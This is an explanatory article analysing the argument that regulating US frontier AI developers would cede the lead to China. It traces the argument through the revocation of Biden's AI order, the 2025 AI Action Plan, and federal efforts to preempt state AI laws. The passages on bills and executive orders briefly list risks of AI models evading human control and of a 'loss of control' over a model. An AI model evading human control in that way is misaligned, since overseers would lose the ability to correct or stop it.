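# The argument that regulating US frontier AI developers would hand China the lead

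## What is the argument that regulating AI companies would hand China the lead?

The race argument is that binding rules on American developers of advanced AI would make the United States lose its lead over China, so the government should avoid them. Since January 2025, officials in Washington have given this as one of their main reasons for regulating these companies lightly. The Trump administration relied on it when revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, and the administration's allies in Congress and the technology industry have also used it to oppose state laws.

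Similar claims came up in earlier disputes over technology law. Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance, collected several in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told a congressional hearing on data privacy that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors unless they had room to innovate in areas like facial recognition. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple warned that antitrust bills then before the House would undermine US technological leadership. The claim about AI goes further, because many of the people who make it believe the technology will decide military as well as commercial standing.

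### Developers, rules and forbearance

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Heavier duties would apply to companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the heaviest would begin at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.

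A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty behind it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before public release, so it is not a binding rule. The FRONTIER bill shows what binding rules might look like. Every covered developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and submit to an annual independent audit. Developers would have to tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a loss of control over it. The largest would pay a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously. Violations of these duties could cost up to $1 million a day each. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model for up to 90 days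 at a time after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

Other proposals would routinely require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Department of Energy in charge of these approvals, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should have standing authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Liability rules require no approval before release but make developers pay for harm afterwards.

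Regulatory forbearance is a government's choice not to impose or enforce rules that it would otherwise think the risks warranted, so leaving a harmless industry alone does not count. The race argument can grant that the risks of AI are real and still recommend leaving the companies alone. People who use it often add that the dangers are exaggerated, but that is a separate claim, and if it were true there would be little need to mention China.

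### The argument at its strongest

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It then says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has nearly the same passage, with "security" in place of "military". The plan's passage on regulation concludes that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

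Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, puts more weight on political values. In remarks published in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he argued that the winner's values will be built into AI, and that a Chinese victory would make the technology a tool for surveillance and control worldwide. He models his policy on Washington's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, which he contrasts with what he describes as Europe's heavy-handed system of prior approval.

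David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's "AI czar" and still advises the White House, said in June 2026 that an "FDA for AI" could make the US lose the AI race to China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Such an agency would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked first in a comparison of models' front-end coding. Sacks responded that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

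None of these statements explains in much detail why a lead of a few months should be worth so much. Prasad and Welch give a fuller account in *AI Race*, an essay written when thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, were calling for a six-month pause in training. *AI Race* distinguishes definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which the danger is being behind at any moment. Its example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither side could build a battleship that ended the contest, but neither thought it could risk being weaker for a few years. AI could raise economic growth so much that the first country to develop it pulls steadily ahead in output, and the essay argues from the history of the Second World War that output decides long wars. Even a brief period of parity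 could be dangerous, because if Chinese leaders thought they had drawn level with the United States and did not expect that to last, they might decide to act against Taiwan while they could.

Proponents argue that most of the harms AI rules address are limited, and that a government can pass a rule a year late but may not be able to recover a military advantage lost to an authoritarian rival. They add that whoever leads will have the most say over the rules the world eventually adopts, so even people who care chiefly about safety have a reason to want the United States in front. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security, but still argued that an American pause would hand the technology's power to adversaries. A pause, however, is much more restrictive than an audit. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if existential safety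 concerns become overwhelming.

### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. China is close enough behind for a modest delay to matter.
2. Binding rules cause such a delay.
3. China would not hold its own developers back too.
4. The security gained from keeping the lead exceeds the security lost by leaving the risks unregulated.

Suppose the United States leads by L months, a rule delays American developers by d months, and Chinese developers lose c months to restraints of their own. The lead is then L − d + c months. Not regulating is the better choice only if the security lost through the change in the lead is greater than the security the rule would have provided. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks says, an approval process that delays American developers by three months would reduce it to between three and six months, provided China loses no time. If China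 also loses three months, the lead stays the same.

If China is years behind, the first premise fails and the United States can absorb the delay. Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that the American lead was large enough to leave time for guardrails, even if they slowed innovation somewhat. By June 2025, CIO Dive reported, Sacks was calling it a "fallacy" that the United States had ever had a lead so large that it could do more or less as it liked. Whether the premise holds can therefore change from year to year.

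If the second premise is false, only an ordinary argument about costs remains. A rule that costs a developer money without delaying its work gives China very little, and lawmakers can weigh it as they would a rule for carmakers. This premise is also the most likely to be true of some rules and false of others, since publishing a document is a very different burden from waiting for a license. A general claim that regulation slows AI therefore doesn't show that a particular bill would.

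The third premise fails if Beijing already restrains its developers for its own reasons, or if it would agree to match American limits. In the first case, American rules put US developers at less of a disadvantage than they seem to. In the second, the argument becomes a reason to negotiate with Beijing.

If the fourth premise fails, the conclusion reverses, because rules are then themselves a security measure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come close to stating this premise. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that he ordered the integration of AI into military systems and asserted that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not reliably do what people intend. He was speaking of the armed forces' own use of AI, but the race argument rests on the same judgment about commercial developers.

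In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the closest published analysis of the argument's structure, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its strategy as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri identifies three assumptions in the argument and rejects them all. The durable lead assumption is that a burst of unregulated development can produce a lasting lead. The low drag assumption is that oversight takes enough time or money to matter in the race, so removing it yields a real gain in speed. The net strategic benefit assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

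Low drag corresponds to the second premise above and net strategic benefit to the fourth. The durable lead assumption is more demanding than the first premise, and probably not every version of the argument needs it. Arbel and Tokson observe that AI competition has no finish line and infer that there is little to win, while Prasad and Welch infer from the same observation that the United States must never fall behind. They disagree about how dangerous it would be to trail for a year, which is a question for the fourth premise. Durability is still a problem for the argument's proponents, because a smaller lead makes each month of delay matter more but also makes it harder to believe that saving a month will secure anything lasting.

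Abiri does not treat Chinese restraint as a separate assumption, and discusses China's rules as part of drag. A note in the paper quotes a January 2025 post in which Sacks complained that Biden's order had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." The claim that China would not do the same should be its own premise, because American compliance records can show how long a rule takes to satisfy, but not what Beijing does or would agree to. A rule might also cause a serious delay at home without changing the gap between the two countries.

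### What would follow from it

People draw at least three conclusions from the race argument: that there should be no rules for AI developers, that there should be no state rules, or that there should be only light federal rules. Few explicitly defend having no rules at all. The Action Plan leaves room for states to pass "prudent laws", and Sacks wants to address risks "in a targeted way". But "every month counts", taken literally, is an argument against any rule that causes a month's delay. It doesn't distinguish light rules from heavy ones, so anyone who wants light federal rules needs a separate test for telling them apart.

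The case against state rules needs a further premise, that fifty sets of requirements take more time to meet than one. China's speed alone is no reason for Congress rather than California to write a given rule. Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025) reported that Sacks described the campaign for a single rulebook as "a question of jurisdiction" and denied that it was an "AI amnesty". Supporters of the FRONTIER bill accept preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) but reject forbearance. The bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on frontier developers, and would impose substantial federal duties instead.

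People tend to blur these distinctions in debate. After a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz said he had asked all four witnesses what would happen if the country adopted a heavy-handed European approach "either at the state level, in a patchwork, or at the federal level". All four agreed it would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Because the question was about heavy-handed rules, senators could not tell from the answer what to think of a light state law or a single federal reporting duty.

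Several other arguments support the same policies and do not depend on China. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, the White House (2025) complained that differing state regimes burden start-ups, that some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, likewise bases a case for preemption on American experience with other digital technologies, where a patchwork of rules proved costly and confusing. But the order also said that a national framework could ensure that the United States "wins the AI race", as quoted in TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025), so readers can easily take its complaints about state laws and its claim about the race as one argument.

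The start-up argument and the race argument concern different companies. A law that requires audits only above $1 billion in AI spending spares nearly every start-up, which should satisfy someone worried about small firms. But it applies to the companies that hold the American lead, which is what people who make the race argument oppose. People can also believe that the United States is in a race with China and still support regulation. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, lawmakers of both parties warned that the United States could lose its technological edge to China unless it strengthened AI safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

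Banks have made a similar argument for much longer about capital, the funding from owners that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. They argue that if their own government requires more capital than foreign governments do, business will move to foreign banks. Like AI regulation, capital requirements are meant to prevent harm that would spread well beyond the industry. Governments have raised and lowered these requirements, negotiated common minimums and lived through banking crises. That history makes it possible to check such predictions against events, which is barely possible with the short record of AI regulation.

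## How was the argument used to revoke the Biden order and write the AI Action Plan?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and that July the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Arbel and Tokson put the race against China "at the center of the administration's deregulatory turn". The documents only partly support this. Trump had promised some of these changes before he took office and was making others across the whole government, and the race argument was sometimes added later as an explanation.

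### What the Biden order required

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, one of which contains the duties it placed on frontier developers. It required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or intended to develop. The term meant a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER bill. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.

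A developer had to report its training activities and how it protected them, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The section set no fines, so any penalty would have had to come from that law. It also did not require developers to wait for an answer or get permission before releasing a model. A company could file its report and continue training, so the delay d in the race argument was close to zero.

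Most of the surrounding safety and security provisions assigned work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidelines for testing models, the Department of Energy was to build testing tools, and the Treasury was to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the order as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

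Two provisions did include steps that could have led to further regulation. One directed officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure, which would have affected the operators of that infrastructure more than AI developers. The other required Commerce to propose a rule for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Under the rule, they would have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. That information would clearly be useful to a government worried about a foreign rival, but the revocation withdrew this instruction along with the rest of the order.

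### The revocation and the reasons for it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a document that cancelled 78 Biden-era orders and actions, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025). The opening section of the document, printed in the Federal Register (2025), justifies the revocations by citing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". The document mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order and never mentions China.

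Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The advisers, working with other officials, had 180 days to produce an action plan.

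This order does not mention China either. It uses the words "leadership" and "dominance" but names no rival, gives no estimate of the American lead, and cites no example of a rule that had slowed anyone down. Its only requirement for AI systems themselves, if the country is to keep its leadership, is that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), comes closer to the race argument. In it, the White House claimed that Biden's order imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. This is the second premise in a general form, since the White House didn't name a requirement or estimate the delay. But the fact sheet first describes the revocation as Trump "fulfilling his promise". It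 also credits the revocation to the order of January 23, although that order refers to Biden's as already revoked. Trump had revoked it three days earlier on other stated grounds, and the White House supplied the AI rationale afterward.

Talk of leadership is weak evidence of a race argument. Biden's order also said that the pace of AI "compels the United States to lead", and the fact sheet mentions that Trump signed an order on American AI leadership in 2019. Biden and Trump disagreed about what leading involved, which for Biden included developing safeguards and promoting them abroad, even among "our competitors".

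Still, most people in Washington in January 2025 would have understood American dominance to mean dominance over China. David Sacks, who had brought up China in his January post against Biden's order, was one of the three advisers in charge of the review. Outside supporters also linked the revocation to China. Grant titled her piece for the Lexington Institute *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, though she too described the revocation as the fulfilment of a campaign pledge.

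Some officials probably had China in mind, but Trump would very likely have revoked the order even if China had been far behind. He had committed himself to revoking it before he took office, and on the day he revoked it he also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with technology.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full public statement of the policy on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would make sure that AI created jobs for American workers.

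Most of his case against regulation was about Europe and large companies. He objected to the European Union's rules on online content, and to privacy rules that he said were so expensive to follow that some small firms blocked European users. He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rule would protect the public or the company. That concern is about competition among developers, and it would apply equally if all of them were American.

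Vance did use the language of a contest, saying the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories. But the loss he warned of was the loss of the technology itself, and that warning doesn't depend on any view about China. He compared AI to the steam engine and predicted that a new industrial revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred people from taking risks.

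Vance turned to foreign adversaries about nine minutes after he first warned about excessive regulation. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He did not name China in this passage, but his warning about cheap, subsidized 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it. He proposed to protect American AI and chips from theft, work with allies and block the ways adversaries acquire the technology, but he did not offer lighter regulation at home as an answer to these adversaries.

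Abiri quotes Vance's warnings about regulation and authoritarian regimes in a single sentence, as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", but they were further apart in his Paris speech than this suggests. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praised the speech, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation, which seems closer to what Vance argued there. He explicitly made the race argument on another occasion. Arbel and Tokson quote his concern that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI controlled by the People's Republic of China).

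### What the Action Plan set out to remove

By July 2025 the race had become the main theme. The White House titled the AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and compared the task to beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. In a preamble that Computer Weekly quotes, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative because the country's competitors were racing to exploit the same technologies. Sacks said on the day of publication that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

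The plan gives a new reason for the revocation, but it is still not Chinese competition. The introduction quotes Vance's claim in Paris that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology, and continues: "That is why President Trump rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one." Vance gave that speech three weeks after the revocation.

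AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's detailed recommendations. They name China in the passages on the electricity grid, censorship in Chinese models and Chinese influence in international bodies. The passage on red tape does not mention China, even though OpenAI's submission for the plan had warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The red-tape passage refers only to maintaining "global leadership", and says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" fairly describes the order's provisions on critical infrastructure, but it also implies that the onerous regime had not yet arrived.

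Supporters of the AI Action Plan named China explicitly. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, praised the plan as action against China's growing influence in AI. The White House published this praise in a collection of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

The plan had very little legal effect by itself. *White House releases ‘America's AI Action Plan’* (2025), a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. Agencies still had to act on them. The plan's recommendations on regulation came in three groups.

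Under the AI Action Plan, the White House would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. The Office of Management and Budget would then work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" its development or use. The legal basis was a general deregulation order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which Trump had signed that January. Agencies would therefore have been looking for rules to cut even without a race with China, so the argument can at most have made AI a higher priority.

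The AI Action Plan calls for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began under Biden. The review is meant to ensure that none rests on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also calls for a review of the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, so that any that impose such a burden can be changed or cancelled. Only the review of investigations is limited to the Biden years. An investigation begun in 2024 is no more likely to help China than one begun in 2025, so distrust of Biden's appointees explains this cut-off better than competition with China does.

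Under the AI Action Plan, agencies that hand out discretionary AI-related money would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The stated reason for the funding condition was that burdensome state rules waste federal money. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested another reason in his notes on the plan. He thought the administration was using federal funds to get a result similar to the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress had just dropped. He added that how strongly the condition deterred states would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related".

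The race argument probably mattered more for the state laws than for the other two groups, because campaigners for the moratorium had relied on it heavily. But the plan gives no test, such as how long a law would delay a frontier model, for distinguishing a "burdensome" state law from a "prudent" one. Even a state legislature that fully accepted the race argument couldn't tell from the plan which bills to drop.

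The plan applies the race argument most carefully to building permits. It argues that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s "while China has rapidly built out their grid", and that environmental permitting makes it almost impossible to build data centers, chip factories and power plants fast enough. It proposes, among other things, exempting many data center projects from environmental review, speeding up permits under the clean air and clean water laws, and opening federal land to construction. The argument here has a named rival, a concrete comparison and a type of rule that does delay companies. But none of it concerns the safety of AI models, and a reader could accept all of it and still want frontier developers audited. The race was also not the only motive, since the introduction promises to reject "radical climate dogma", an aim Trump had declared on his first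 day without mentioning AI.

### Rules against ideological bias

One part of the plan adds a burden for frontier developers by limiting federal purchases of large language models to companies that ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. Trump signed a separate order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day the plan came out.

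It is difficult to derive any of this from the race argument. A company that wants federal contracts has to check its models against a standard that is hard to define, which takes staff and time like any other compliance task. That would be an odd requirement to introduce if every month counted. In the same set of notes on the White House plan, Caleb Withers, also of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that a model's leanings often come from its training data rather than from a decision by the developer. Officials would need a way to tell these cases apart.

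The objection to ideological AI appears, almost unchanged, in the January 23 order, Vance's speech and the Action Plan, but only the plan mentions China by name. This suggests that the administration held the objection independently of the rivalry with China and would have acted on it anyway. The plan does connect the two once, when it directs government testers to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

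### What the plan kept and added

The AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that the most powerful ones may soon pose new national security risks, including in cyberattacks and the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The White House accepted these risks and still declined to put binding rules on developers, which is regulatory forbearance in the strict sense.

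The plan gave much of the testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI would test frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. Biden's order had required companies to give the government the results of their own tests. Government experts might learn more by testing the models themselves, as the plan proposed, but they could do so only if the company cooperated. Trump kept the approach voluntary in his June 2026 order on sharing models before release.

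The plan justifies this testing by arguing that America leads, so the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The rivalry with China is usually cited as a reason to regulate less, but here it led to more oversight, because the plan treats America's lead as a reason to examine its models closely.

CAISI would also compare American models with those of adversaries and assess the state of international competition in AI. Defense and intelligence agencies would regularly compare how widely each country's security services had adopted the technology. These are sensible things to find out, and the first premise depends on them. The White House asked for them in the same document in which it had already declared a race and drawn conclusions about regulation from it.

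The plan keeps the Biden order's aim of securing AI systems but drops its requirement that developers report how they guard their model weights. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials would work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. The government would write technical standards for high-security data centers, and a new center would circulate warnings about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. The race argument does little to justify dropping the reporting requirement. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, the US could quickly lose much of its lead, so a security rule that delayed developers by a few weeks might well preserve more of the lead than it used up.

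The biosecurity measures are stricter. Every institution that receives federal money for scientific research would have to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is close to a binding rule, since an institution that broke it could presumably lose its funding, but it applies to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI developers. The plan's stated reason for the requirement is the danger that AI could help malicious people make pathogens, and the race argument seems to have had no part in it.

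The rivalry with China shaped the plan's export controls more than any other part. The plan recommends stronger enforcement of the limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, possibly with features in the chips that reveal their location, and new controls on components of chipmaking equipment. It also calls for pressing allies to adopt the same restrictions, with tariffs if necessary. Export controls are binding rules that reduce American companies' sales, but the administration could accept them because they are meant to slow China down, which means raising c in the earlier formula. It did not always follow this reasoning. In another note on the White House plan, Janet Egan, a colleague of Chilukuri and Withers, observed that Trump had already rescinded Biden's global framework for controlling access to AI chips and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. She saw an overall shift from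 restricting American AI technology to promoting it overseas.

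## How has the argument been used against state AI laws?

California came close to imposing binding rules on frontier developers in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it that August.

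OpenAI wrote to Wiener that month to oppose the bill, arguing that federal policies, not state ones, should protect America's edge in AI. The company also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. That concern is separate from the argument about China, which gains nothing when an engineer moves from California to Texas.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that had little to do with foreign rivals. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was being used in a risky setting. He also wrote that California did not need to wait for Congress.

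### What the enacted laws require

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide when to use a model internally. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

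New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) closely follow the California law. Both shorten the usual reporting period to 72 hours, allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and require large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state. Illinois also requires independent audits.

None of the three laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls California's law "light-touch" and notes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms. Under Illinois's law, the audited company pays its auditor, and no agency has explicit power to write detailed auditing standards. These are weaknesses if the aim is safety, but they also make it hard to believe the laws delay developers much.

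Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It did not address catastrophic risk, and it would have applied to a small company selling software that ranks job applicants, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the software. Colorado delayed the law and then replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

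### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

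Senator Cruz, who had been warning that heavy-handed state rules would help China, led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium. To keep it in a budget bill, he made it a condition on federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment striking the moratorium from the bill. Cruz blamed outside interests and said China was among those who hated the moratorium.

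The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Still, many Republicans clearly did not want the moratorium, which would have survived with enough of their support.

Blackburn's reason was that Congress had not yet passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy, and she said it could not block states from protecting their citizens until it did. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to stop AI companies from imitating musicians' voices, which was important to Nashville's music industry. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of large technology companies, had also promised to try to remove the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders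 to drop it because it would cancel laws their states had already passed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, whose vote alone could have defeated the House bill, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted against it if she had.

Few of these Republicans denied that the United States was competing with China. They thought states should be able to protect their residents, especially children, and that Congress was offering nothing in return for taking that power away. The race argument is not much of a reply to these objections, because a law against cloning a singer's voice or a rule about software that screens job applicants does not slow down the training of a frontier model. The moratorium covered far more than the threat from China could justify, even if its supporters were right about that threat.

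A narrower moratorium, limited to laws about developing frontier models, would have fit the argument better. Its supporters could also have pointed out that most leading developers are based in California, so a single state legislature might slow the country's progress. California's legislators are not responsible for national defense and have little reason to consider the American lead. But this is an argument for letting Congress decide how strict the rules should be, and under the moratorium Congress would not have set any.

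### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters tried again that November, when House leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. President Trump backed them in a post demanding one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Without one, he wrote, China would easily catch up with the United States in the AI race. He told Congress to put the standard in the defense bill or pass it separately. Republicans again disagreed among themselves, and the final bill, released in early December, left preemption out.

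Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and presented excessive state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and federal money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

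The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. These claims have little to do with the race argument. For example, a judge who hears a commerce claim has to consider how the law affects trade between the states, which doesn't depend on how far behind China is.

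The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Commerce was supposed to identify those laws by March 11, but the Washington Legal Foundation reported on June 22 that the department had still not published its evaluation. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat still influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. They could not tell which bills would cost the state money, which may have made them more cautious than a published list would have. Nationally, though, state AI legislation kept increasing in 2026, with bills from both parties.

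The administration's main target was Colorado's discrimination law. The December order singled it out on the ground that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, and the Justice Department intervened in court against it. The law was an odd first target if the main concern was China, because it was not about training frontier models, and California's SB 53, which does cover that, was already in force. The choice makes more sense as part of the administration's campaign against what it regards as ideological bias in AI.

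The White House's March 2026 recommendations for a federal law called on Congress to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, but it put the administration in conflict with both Republican-led and Democratic-led states that had passed AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the recommendations, the Action Plan and the December order as parts of one strategy to remove perceived obstacles to American AI so that the country wins the race, particularly against China.

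### One rulebook or none

Trump's November post combined the China argument with the patchwork argument, and the two have different conclusions. The patchwork argument is that companies waste time and money when fifty states regulate the same thing in fifty ways. It would be just as strong if China had no AI industry, and people have made it about car emissions, food labels and data privacy. A single federal law would solve the problem whether it was lax or strict, so a company that objects only to inconsistency should be content with a strict one.

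The race argument is about how long rules delay American developers, regardless of how many governments write them. Fifty state laws that all required the same published document would hardly delay developers, but a single federal agency that took three months to approve each new model would delay them a great deal. So someone who accepts only the race argument should prefer fifty light laws to one heavy one, even though the patchwork argument supports the opposite choice.

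The patchwork argument could not justify the moratorium, because the moratorium would have removed many sets of state rules without creating a federal set. Its supporters needed another reason to prefer no rules to a single set, and they used the threat from China as that reason. The phrase "one federal standard" is also easier to defend in public than "no standard for ten years".

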